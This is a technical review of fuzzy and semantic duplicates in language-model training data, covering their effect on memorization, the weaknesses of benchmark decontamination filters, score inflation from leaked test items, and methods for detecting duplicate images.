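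The estimate of how many fuzzy duplicates remain is probably too high. The team counted a fuzzy duplicate as removed only if it shared a run of text with the chosen sequence, but in actual deduplication fuzzy duplicates would also match one another, so more of them would be removed. The sequences are also unusual. The team chose them for their many exact copies and does not expect a random passage to have many fuzzy duplicates.

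These counts also complicate earlier studies that relied on copies already in a corpus, such as Carlini and colleagues'. In a 2024 version of their paper, Shilov and colleagues call fuzzy duplicates a major confounding factor in such work, because a passage with many exact copies usually has many uncounted altered ones too. In SlimPajama, sequences with 100 exact copies and sequences with 1,000 both had about ten times as many matches when the search allowed 20 to 24 edits. If that ratio held at every count, Carlini's curve would keep its slope, since its horizontal axis is logarithmic, but each point would represent more repetition than its label shows.

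### Text that models complete after its removal

If altered copies support memorization, deleting exact copies should leave some of it in place. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then prompted each one with the first 25 tokens of every training document. The 1.6-billion-parameter model produced the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 sequences. The team deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

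Deleting exact 50-token matches removed only 0.05% of the training tokens, and the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences verbatim. Stricter filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run with one of the sequences. With runs of five tokens, the share still completed fell to about 1%, but the filter deleted 31% of the corpus. It deleted that much partly because it protected so many sequences at once, and they contain plenty of common five-token phrases. A filter for a handful of private documents would delete far less.

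Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for passages less than 20 edits away from a few of the sequences that survived deletion, and found near-duplicates of every one. Typical sequences came from a genealogy site that asks where a family came from, with a new surname on each page, and from study guides with a standard citation format. The few completions that survived the five-token filter were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the exact text. Such guesses were also easier than in the standard test because the prompts and continuations were only 25 tokens long, half the usual length.

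The team then reversed the experiment by taking recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a news article and a blog post, and training existing models further on up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one test, each version had a different random selection of about half its tokens replaced. Even a model with 500 million parameters could then complete the original verbatim. Cutting the text into short pieces worked much worse, and most models failed when trained on 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens.

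Liu and colleagues see near-duplicates as a weakness of Goldfish loss, the token-skipping method the Apertus team used. If a corpus contains several versions of a passage and the skipped tokens differ between them, the model can recover the whole text. The Apertus team inserted identical copies, so its good results don't show whether the method also works on altered ones.

These experiments also raise the question of what it means for a text to be in the training data. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) describes a journalist who sues a developer because a model recites his article, and then receives ten trillion tokens of training data to search. An exact search could find nothing even if the model had learned the article from altered copies. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a passage as part of the training data if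 the data contains a sequence of the same length within a set distance of it. The comparison texts in their extraction test, which are meant to be unseen, must therefore have no near-copies in the training data either.

### Finding near-copies in model output

Measurements of copying in generated text can also miss near-copies. Lee and colleagues counted 50-token runs from the training data, a method that would treat an output as entirely original if it changed one token in every 40. *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation* (Peng, Wang and Deng, 2023) presents a search for such near-copies and applies it to text from four GPT-2 models of different sizes.

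The search compares passages by their sets of single tokens instead of by longer shingles. If no token repeats, two 100-token passages that differ in ten tokens have a similarity of 90/110, or about 0.82, versus 0.41 with five-token shingles. With half the tokens replaced, the single-token similarity is still 0.33. But the measure ignores token order, so a fully shuffled passage scores 1.0 even though shuffling cuts ρ by more than half.

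The harder problem is that a near-copy can start and end anywhere. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 452,676 passages of at least 50 tokens, and a MinHash signature for each would be impractical. But neighbouring passages mostly share the same minimum. If the token with the smallest hash in the whole text is the 600th, every passage that includes that token has the same minimum, and one record can cover them all. The program stores that record, splits the text at the token, and repeats the process on both halves until the pieces are shorter than the minimum length. Peng and colleagues proved that for a text of n different tokens and a minimum length of t, this takes an average of

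2(n + 1)/(t + 1) − 1

records per hash function. For the 1,000-token text, that is about 38. Developers could use the same kind of index to look for fuzzy duplicates within a training corpus, although they would have to query it with the corpus itself, which is far larger than a sample of model output.

### Shared words or shared meaning

A search like this is enough only if fuzzy duplicates increase memorization by repeating a passage's words. Shilov and colleagues tested whether shared meaning also matters. When they replaced ten tokens with words that fit the context, ρ was 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random words. They also had three language models paraphrase the passages, and counted the four-token sequences each paraphrase shared with the original.

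| Changed version | ρ | Shared four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 15.5 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29.4 |
| 25 tokens replaced with random words | 0.29 | 32.8 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random words | 0.34 | 41.8 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording added more to memorization, but even the most effective added no more than passages in which random words had replaced a fifth of the tokens. Shilov's team concludes that memorization depends mostly on shared tokens. Meaning may still play a small part, since GPT-4o's paraphrases added slightly more than the passages with 25 random words, despite sharing fewer runs of tokens with the original. The difference could also arise because a paraphrase tends to change some phrases entirely and leave others alone, which preserves longer runs.

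The low values for paraphrases limit some of the warnings drawn from the study. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), a news article from the researchers' university, describes colleagues who each ask a chatbot for help with a different document about one confidential project. Those documents would share less wording with each other than a paraphrase shares with its original. If a developer trained on the conversations, the model would be more likely to retain names and phrases that recur in all the documents than to retain any one document.

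The translation study by Kazdan and colleagues suggests that meaning matters more in capable models. Besides translations, they tested lightly edited texts, such as copies with 5% of the words dropped or every other letter capitalized. As models became more capable, the gradients (training directions) of these copies also became more like the original's. The gradients also became more similar during training, and this took fewer steps in larger models.

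They also derived what this would cost. Suppose a developer draws n training texts at random from K different meanings, and the gradients of two wordings of one meaning align to a degree a, between 0 and 1. The texts are then worth about

n / (1 + a(n − 1)/K)

independent ones. Ten million texts with a million meanings would be worth about 9.1 million if a is 0.01, but only 1.7 million if a is 0.5. The formula rests on simplified assumptions about gradients, and the team's training runs used only exact copies.

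Shilov's team tested whether a model recognizes a passage's exact wording after training on altered versions, while Kazdan's team measured how alike the training signals from two versions are and did not test memorization. A model might learn an article's facts from its German translation, so that training on the English original added little, yet be unable to recite the English. The findings also agree for small models, since Kazdan's weaker models responded mainly to surface features such as language and capitalization.

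They could conflict for larger models. A small training step on one text lowers the error on another roughly in proportion to how well their gradients align. If the gradients of a passage and its translation were equally large and had a cosine similarity of 0.5, one step on the translation would lower the error on the original by about half as much as a step on the original. Membership inference relies on that error, so the translation should have a ρ well above zero. But the effect might fade over the rest of training, and gradient alignment is weak evidence of whether a model could recite the passage.

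Shilov's results can't rule this out. The team tested paraphrases on only one model, with 1.3 billion parameters. Its comparison of model sizes, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, covered only token replacement. In that comparison, the smallest model had a slightly higher ρ than the others. The team notes that larger models trained from scratch may differ.

Liu's experiments suggest that shared tokens are not the whole explanation either. The team randomly flipped the capitalization in one set of texts, which can turn a sentence into an almost entirely different sequence of tokens. Models trained on these texts could often complete the original if the team ignored capitalization, and larger models generally did better. The models had evidently linked different spellings of the same words, although this is a much weaker ability than linking a sentence to its translation.

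An experiment like Hubble could settle the question. Researchers would write passages about invented people and randomly assign each one to appear in the training data as exact copies, lightly edited copies, paraphrases with little shared wording, translations, or not at all. They would train models of perhaps 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch on the same corpus, then measure ρ for the original wording and test how well each model answers questions about the invented facts. One model of each size could cover every condition, since Hubble's insertions took up less than 0.1% of its corpus. If ρ for translations stayed near zero at every size while the answers improved, semantic duplicates would mainly waste computation. If ρ rose with model size, developers of large models would have to search for copies by meaning to limit verbatim memorization, and would delete more legitimate text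 as a result.

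## Benchmark items that decontamination misses

A paraphrase adds little to a model's verbatim memory of a passage, but it can still reveal the answer to a test question. Decontamination searches training data for benchmark items to prevent this.

Decontamination compares far fewer pairs of texts than deduplication does. A benchmark of 1,000 questions and a corpus of a billion documents form 10<sup>12</sup> pairs, while the documents form 5×10<sup>17</sup> pairs with each other, so with the same total compute a developer can use 500,000 times as much on each pair in decontamination. But decontamination has to remove every copy of a benchmark item, instead of leaving one as deduplication does.

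Even if deduplication finds only half of the pairs among ten copies, it can still reduce them to about one document, because it can link two copies through a third. A decontamination filter compares each document only with the test item, so if it catches each copy with probability 0.5, five of the ten remain on average.

If a filter independently finds each of k copies with probability q, it removes all of them with probability q<sup>k</sup>. The table lists this probability for several values.

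| Copies of the item | q = 0.90 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

If each benchmark item has 20 copies and a filter finds 95% of copies, it removes all 20 for only 36% of items. To have a 95% chance of removing all 20, the filter would have to find 99.7% of copies.

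Real copies are not independent. A filter treats identical copies identically, so k should count only distinct versions of an item. The filter also tends to catch or miss similar versions together, so the probability that an item is clean is somewhat higher than q<sup>k</sup>. Removing near-duplicates before decontamination lowers k. A developer can also delete every document in the same duplicate cluster as a match, so that catching one copy removes the others in its cluster.

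### Filters in use

Spiesberger and colleagues list the decontamination methods disclosed in nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every named method checks for shared wording. The n-gram lengths range from 10 to 20, and 13 is the most common. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic method but doesn't describe it.

For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words shared by a training document and a test item. Changing the 13th and 26th words of a 38-word question leaves three runs of 12 words, so this check misses the altered question. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters, or about eight words. This check catches copies with more frequent edits, but still misses those with one word changed in every eight.

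Both rules can miss short questions. The MBPP item "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." has 10 words and 48 characters, so a filter that requires a full-length match under either rule can't match the question on its own.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a more elaborate filter, adapted from a tool by the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of Olmo. The tool splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, and indexes short runs of tokens from each. When a training document contains one of these runs, the tool extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare runs count for more, and short items have to match more closely. The K2 team removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher. It also lengthened the runs for questions from the default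 five tokens to eight, which reduces false alarms but misses questions whose edits leave no eight tokens in a row unchanged.

The team removed 88,625 documents, which contained 197,149 matches in total. About 87% of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies. Either edited copies are rare or the filter seldom scores them high enough to flag them, and the count isn't enough to determine which. The team acknowledges that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated items.

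The matches also give a rough estimate of k. GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, has 1,319 test problems and accounted for 5,218 matches, or about four copies per problem, not counting those the filter missed.

The K2-Horizon team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Tests of a K2-Horizon model on the other benchmarks may include items that the scan found and the team left in the data.

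Comparing embeddings avoids the dependence on wording. *Nemotron-CC-Math* computed an embedding for every document and for every question and answer in four benchmarks, then removed documents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any benchmark question or answer. This removed less than 0.002% of documents, partly because most of the source data had already been decontaminated. But the method also compares whole documents, so it can miss a page that quotes one question among many paragraphs, because the page's embedding mostly reflects the other text.

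The 0.9 threshold may also be too strict. When Spiesberger's team had a language model judge pairs of training texts and test items, the share of true duplicates rose steeply between similarities of 0.4 and 0.7. The two teams used different embedding models, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a 0.9 cutoff on the Spiesberger team's scale would miss many duplicates.

### Searching corpora for test items

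Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built Infini-gram mini, a compressed index that can find any exact string in 46 TB of text. They used it to check up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping 50-character strings and called it dirty if at least 80% of the strings occurred somewhere in a corpus. The table gives the percentage of items that were dirty when checked against the Pile, the web corpus that the DataComp-LM project released, and two Common Crawl snapshots, labelled by year and week.

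| Benchmark | Pile | DataComp-LM | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| MBPP | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
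| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SQuAD figures overstate the problem because, for reading comprehension, the team searched for the passage and not the question, and a model that has read a passage still has to answer questions about it. The matches are more serious for the other benchmarks. A language model sorted the dirty items by type, and in the DataComp-LM corpus 82.6% of them appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark. Another 10.9% appeared without the answer, and about 1% were false matches.

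The search is case-sensitive and finds only exact strings, so small changes can hide an item. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows for such changes by representing each word as a vector and accepting phrases whose words have similar vectors. It applies small penalties for inserting or deleting common words. To avoid trying every combination of similar words, it builds each phrase one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus.

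They checked 2,564 items from seven benchmarks against 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text. Exact matching flagged 338 items, or 13.2%. The softer search flagged 36 more, and they read all of them and confirmed 29. Of these, 18 were lightly altered copies, some differing only by an added comma. The other 11 were the same problem with different numbers. For example, a problem in the MATH benchmark gives the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11, and the corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

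Soft matching raised the number of confirmed items by about 9%. This may undercount altered copies, because the search is still fairly strict. It compares words one to one, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States" and would probably miss a question restated in a new order.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Exact matching found at most 1.4% of MBPP in any corpus, but a search by meaning gives a very different result. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3. They embedded all of the data for the later training phases and a random 1% of the text for pretraining, the long first phase. This came to about 260 GB and took two days on eight GPUs. Embedding all of the pretraining text would take about 200 days on the same GPUs, or two days on 800, which a large developer could afford.

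For each test item, the team took 100 close matches from each dataset and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether the training text posed the same task or one that included it. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs Flash accepted. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

The team labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs labelled exact or equivalent. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any group of non-duplicates.

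The team treats its prevalence figures as lower bounds because it searched only a sample and the judge missed many true pairs. But false positives can also inflate a count of items with at least one duplicate, because each candidate checked is another chance for a false match. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts, an item with no duplicates would still have a 63% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates.

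False positives can't explain the MBPP result, because the judges accepted about 40% of the sampled matches. The CodeForces result is less certain. The first judge accepted none of 46 hand-labelled CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or shared only a technique, but a sample that small could easily miss a 1% error rate. The second judge must have removed some false positives, but the team doesn't report how many.

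### Filters tested on semantic duplicates

Spiesberger's team then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each one removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's 13-word overlap | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
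| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Two methods made for code | not run | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| All methods combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The test is somewhat unfair to the filters because Olmo 3's developers had already tried to remove benchmark items, which may have eliminated some of the easiest matches. The filters still missed some close copies. The team classed 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs as nearly word-for-word restatements, more than all the methods combined removed.

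The team got better results by fine-tuning two open models on a small set of Gemini labels to recognize semantic duplicates. On held-out pairs, the models found 84% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP, with precision above 97%. But even at 89% recall, a model has only about a 10% chance of catching all the duplicates of an item that has 20 independent ones. The search covered 1% of the pretraining text and found tens of duplicates for a typical MBPP problem, so the full corpus probably holds far more.

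Ordinary mistakes can matter more than the choice of filter. The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the data for the last phase of Olmo 3's training. A 13-word filter would catch exact copies of long puzzles, so the developers presumably had not used one to check that data against ZebraLogic. The developers have since fixed the error.

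### What leaked items do to a score

Suppose a model would score a on a benchmark without contamination, and a′ on items that have leaked into its training data. If the leaked items are a random share c of the benchmark, the observed accuracy is

a + c(a′ − a)

If a fifth of a benchmark's items had leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 60% that got 90% of the leaked items right would score 66%, which is 6 points too high (0.2 × 30).

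Leaks are rarely random, so the bracket in the formula should use the model's clean accuracy on the leaked items. If the leaked fifth is hard items, on which the model would otherwise score 30%, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12 points, and the observed score is 72%. If it is easy items, on which the model would otherwise score 90%, there is no gain. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates, so the simple formula may overstate inflation there.

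Dropping the leaked items doesn't fully correct the score either. In the example with hard items, the model scores 67.5% on the other four fifths of the benchmark, still 7.5 points above its true accuracy. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulated this problem with 500-item test sets, 30% contaminated, drawn from the benchmarks inserted into the Hubble models' training data. When hard items had leaked, they could recover the clean score only by also estimating which of those items the model would have got right without the leak.

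One proposal is for developers to deliberately insert a few test items a known number of times and use them to calibrate a detector of memorized items. Ten inserted items were enough to calibrate a simple detector. The detectors had an AUC close to 1 for items with 64 or more copies in the training data, but only 0.52 to 0.56 for items with a single copy, so lightly leaked items mostly go unnoticed.

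The formula also assumes that a leak affects only the leaked items. If training on them raises accuracy on the remaining items by s, the score rises by a further (1 − c)s. Wei and colleagues don't correct for this spillover because they regard it as real generalization, while Spiesberger and colleagues consider it another source of inflation.

### Experiments with planted test items

Early experiments concentrated on the leaked items. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on rephrased test items from benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K, and the models' scores on those items rose. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, the study did not use a realistic rate of contamination or test whether the gains extended to other items in the same benchmark.

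For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues inserted items from several benchmarks into the training data at random, as they did with book passages. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of an item raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks: PopQA, which asks factual questions; HellaSwag; and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy on items left out of the training data barely changed, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag.

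WinoGrande asks what a word in a sentence refers to. The team inserted some of its test items into the training data as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. The models did worse on leaked items in the format they had not seen than on items that had never leaked.

In the same study, models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the original questions. Yet models trained on paraphrased biographies could recall the facts in them. At high copy counts, the larger model trained on paraphrases recalled a person's details from the name alone better than one trained on exact copies. So paraphrases can teach facts without raising scores on the questions they paraphrase, at least in models of this size.

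The results of Spiesberger's team suggest the opposite, but their experiments were different. They fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on duplicates of half of a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. They used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as long stories. Each mystery was generated from a logical outline, and the team made duplicates by writing a new story from the same outline. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the problems and wrote alternative solutions.

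The table gives percent accuracy on the half the model had trained on, the unseen half, and a related control benchmark. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (another set of short programming problems) for MBPP.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
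| MuSR, new story from the same outline | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

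On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely raised accuracy, and puzzles with all three changes lowered it by about nine points. The team suspects that these puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

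On MBPP, exact duplicates mostly helped with the seen items, while semantic duplicates gave a smaller gain on both seen and unseen items. As a check, the team trained models on non-duplicate corpus texts whose embeddings were close to those of the benchmark items. Accuracy hardly changed on MuSR and MBPP but fell to 22.9% on ZebraLogic.

The smaller gains call for caution because accuracy can vary between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one model for Greek reasoning three times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy varied by 7.7 points. The error estimates from Spiesberger's team cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The MuSR gain is too large to be explained by the choice of seed, but the 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP items could be.

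### Contamination at a realistic rate

In the experiments above, the duplicates made up all or most of the fine-tuning data. To test lower rates, the team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of half of the MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 items. It trained one model on this mixture, one on the clean examples, and one on a version with exact duplicates, each for ten passes. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

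| Model | Half of the mysteries | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, which makes a chance result from a single training run less likely. But in Olmo 3, the gap appeared only after the fifth pass, and part of it arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

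The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples comes from MBPP, where judges accepted about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts as duplicates. If each of MBPP's 257 test problems had duplicates at this rate, with no overlap, about a tenth of the training text would duplicate some MBPP problem. This seems too high for a general corpus, unless many texts count as duplicates of several problems. The team also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows how contamination at this rate would affect MuSR scores, not how inflated they are now.

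### How much of this counts as contamination

The definition of a semantic duplicate is broad enough to include different problems that the same algorithm solves, which make up 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, and many textbooks give the method for solving the second.

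A competent programmer should know that method. Deleting every such text to protect the benchmark would also remove much of what a model needs to learn programming. Training on similar functions is legitimate preparation if MBPP measures whether a model can write common short functions, but it inflates the score if people use MBPP as evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to unseen items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The MuSR gain may come largely from learning how to work through its mysteries, since the model's accuracy approached that of its teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%. In a separate run with exact duplicates, the model reached 82.5% with solutions by a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 87.1% with solutions by Opus. This suggests that both the presence of the items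 and the quality of the worked solutions contributed to the gain.

For MuSR, the comparison with similar non-duplicates doesn't show whether duplicates raised scores by leaking test items or by giving practice at the task. The closest texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and included no problems like MuSR's, so training on them gave no such practice. A better comparison would use new mysteries that the same program generated from new outlines. If these raised scores as much as the duplicates did, the gain would come from practising the task, whether or not any test item had leaked.

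The team acknowledges that its control benchmarks are also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark could hardly register a modest improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the control that best matches its paired benchmark, MBPP, and the gain did transfer to it. Scores rose 11.7 points on HumanEval, more than on the unseen half of MBPP. The case for shallow generalization therefore rests mainly on MuSR, whose control, TrueDetective, was unlikely to show a gain even if reasoning had improved modestly.

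Spiesberger and colleagues also consider a broader objection, that developers may aim to train models on every common task rather than have them generalize to new ones. They accept this as a possible goal but argue that developers who pursue it should say so when they report scores. They describe benchmark gains as partly shallow but not illusory.

### Evidence from new and rewritten tests

Researchers can rewrite a benchmark to measure how much contamination inflates scores, without having to search the training data. If a model has memorized items, its score should fall when the wording changes and the difficulty stays the same.

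*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) applies this test to ProntoQA, a set of logic problems generated by a script. The researchers replaced all the names and concepts, for example "animal" with "angel", and tested the models again. They found no significant contamination in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi 4 or Gemma 3 12B, but Falcon3 10B's accuracy dropped significantly. With a plain prompt, Gemini scored 89.7% on the original and 99.3% on the new version. This test detects only memorized wording, because a model that had learned ProntoQA's reasoning patterns from other examples would do equally well on both versions.

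Comparing models' scores on old and new benchmarks avoids that limitation. Li and Flanigan (2024), cited in Wei and colleagues' Hubble paper, showed that models do better on datasets released before their training cutoff than on later ones. Contamination would produce this gap, but newer benchmarks may also be harder.

A score gap between parts of one benchmark may also point to leaked items. HellaSwag takes some of its items from descriptions of videos and others from WikiHow, a website of instructions. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, reports that these models did about equally well on both parts, while stronger models showed gaps of up to 15 points. Models also differed less on the video items. These results would fit training on WikiHow pages, although the two parts may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Xu's team found no dirty HellaSwag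 items in any corpus, so if the gap reflects leaked text, exact matching missed it.

New test problems can soon appear in web crawls. Xu's team found none of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in the Pile or DataComp-LM corpora, which were collected before the problems existed. It found 3 of them in the Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025, about a year after the contest.

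## Duplicate images, image generators and vision benchmarks

Saving a photograph again as a JPEG slightly changes most of its pixel values, so searching for identical pieces, as text detectors do with shingles, would find almost nothing. Image detectors instead reduce each picture to a short code or vector that should stay nearly the same after ordinary edits. They mostly miss copies whose edits change that code or vector.

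### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that describes a picture's overall appearance. One common version, pHash, shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels, measures the strength of 64 broad patterns of light and dark, and records whether each strength is above or below the median. Two pictures match if their hashes differ in only a few bits, as with SimHash for text.

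Recompressing or resizing a picture hardly affects the broad patterns, so the hash barely changes. Cropping shifts the patterns, and mirroring reverses the sign of half of them. A picture and its mirror image therefore differ in about 32 of the 64 bits, as many as two unrelated pictures do on average. A developer can catch mirror images by hashing each picture's mirror image as well, but there are too many possible crops to hash them all.

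### Embeddings

Embeddings are less sensitive to such changes. Many developers use CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. LAION, which publishes very large datasets of captioned web images, has computed CLIP embeddings for its data, so anyone can search those embeddings without processing the images again.

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, tested how well CLIP finds altered copies. They edited 5,000 of the 31,783 photographs in Flickr30k, then searched the whole collection for the originals. CLIP usually ranked the original first after cropping, mirroring, resizing or added noise. DINOv2, a Meta network trained on images without captions, coped best with colour changes but did poorly on crops and rotations.

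Deduplication needs a cutoff, so ranking the original first isn't enough. At a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.95, CLIP caught every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones, and only 8% of the altered ones at 0.98. Some of the edits were harsh, such as inverting all the colours, so CLIP would probably catch a larger share of ordinary web copies.

A lower cutoff would catch more copies but also produce more false matches. Even at 0.95, up to two in ten million pairs of different Flickr30k photographs matched. At that rate, a picture would have about 85 false matches among the 407 million images in LAION-400M. The real rate in LAION-400M must be far lower, because Ramos and colleagues found matches there for only 2% to 11% of the images in the benchmarks they checked. Even so, there is little room to lower the cutoff on a large dataset.

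CLIP is poorly suited to detecting copies because it is trained to give similar embeddings to pictures with similar captions, including photographs of two different dogs. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SSCD, a network trained specifically to recognize copies. Each training step makes two altered versions of every picture in a batch, using blurs, crops, rotations, overlaid text, emoji and JPEG compression. It then pulls the embeddings of the two versions together and pushes those of different pictures apart.

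An extra loss term pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour among the other pictures. This spreads the embeddings evenly, so a single cutoff works about equally well for all pictures. The term made the network better at detecting copies and worse at classifying objects.

The team tested SSCD on DISC2021, which has a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are altered copies of references. The table gives the average precision when one cutoff applies to all queries. A perfect detector would score 100. All the networks were trained on ImageNet.

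| Detector | Numbers per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, a general-purpose network | 2,048 | 13.1 |
| DINO, a larger general-purpose network | 1,500 | 32.2 |
| SSCD | 512 | 56.8 |
| SSCD, compressed | 256 | 51.1 |

SSCD is imprecise on images that contain only text, and it sometimes matches different photographs of the same landmark. It also tends to miss collages where the copied image fills only a small area, much as document-level Jaccard similarity misses a quoted paragraph. On another test set, NDEC, SSCD scored only 23.3, according to *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024).

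### Compressed search

An SSCD embedding of 512 numbers takes about 2 KB, so two billion of them take about 4 TB. To search that many, programs usually group the embeddings around tens of thousands of centres and search only the groups nearest the query. They also shrink each embedding by product quantization, which cuts it into pieces and replaces each piece with the one-byte number of the closest of 256 stored examples.

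Both steps miss some duplicate pairs. An altered copy can land in a group that the search never visits, and rounding makes the distances between embeddings less accurate. As with graph search, developers have to measure how many pairs they miss. Ramos's team found that a single compressed index of LAION-400M retrieved matches poorly, so they had to build a separate index for every million images.

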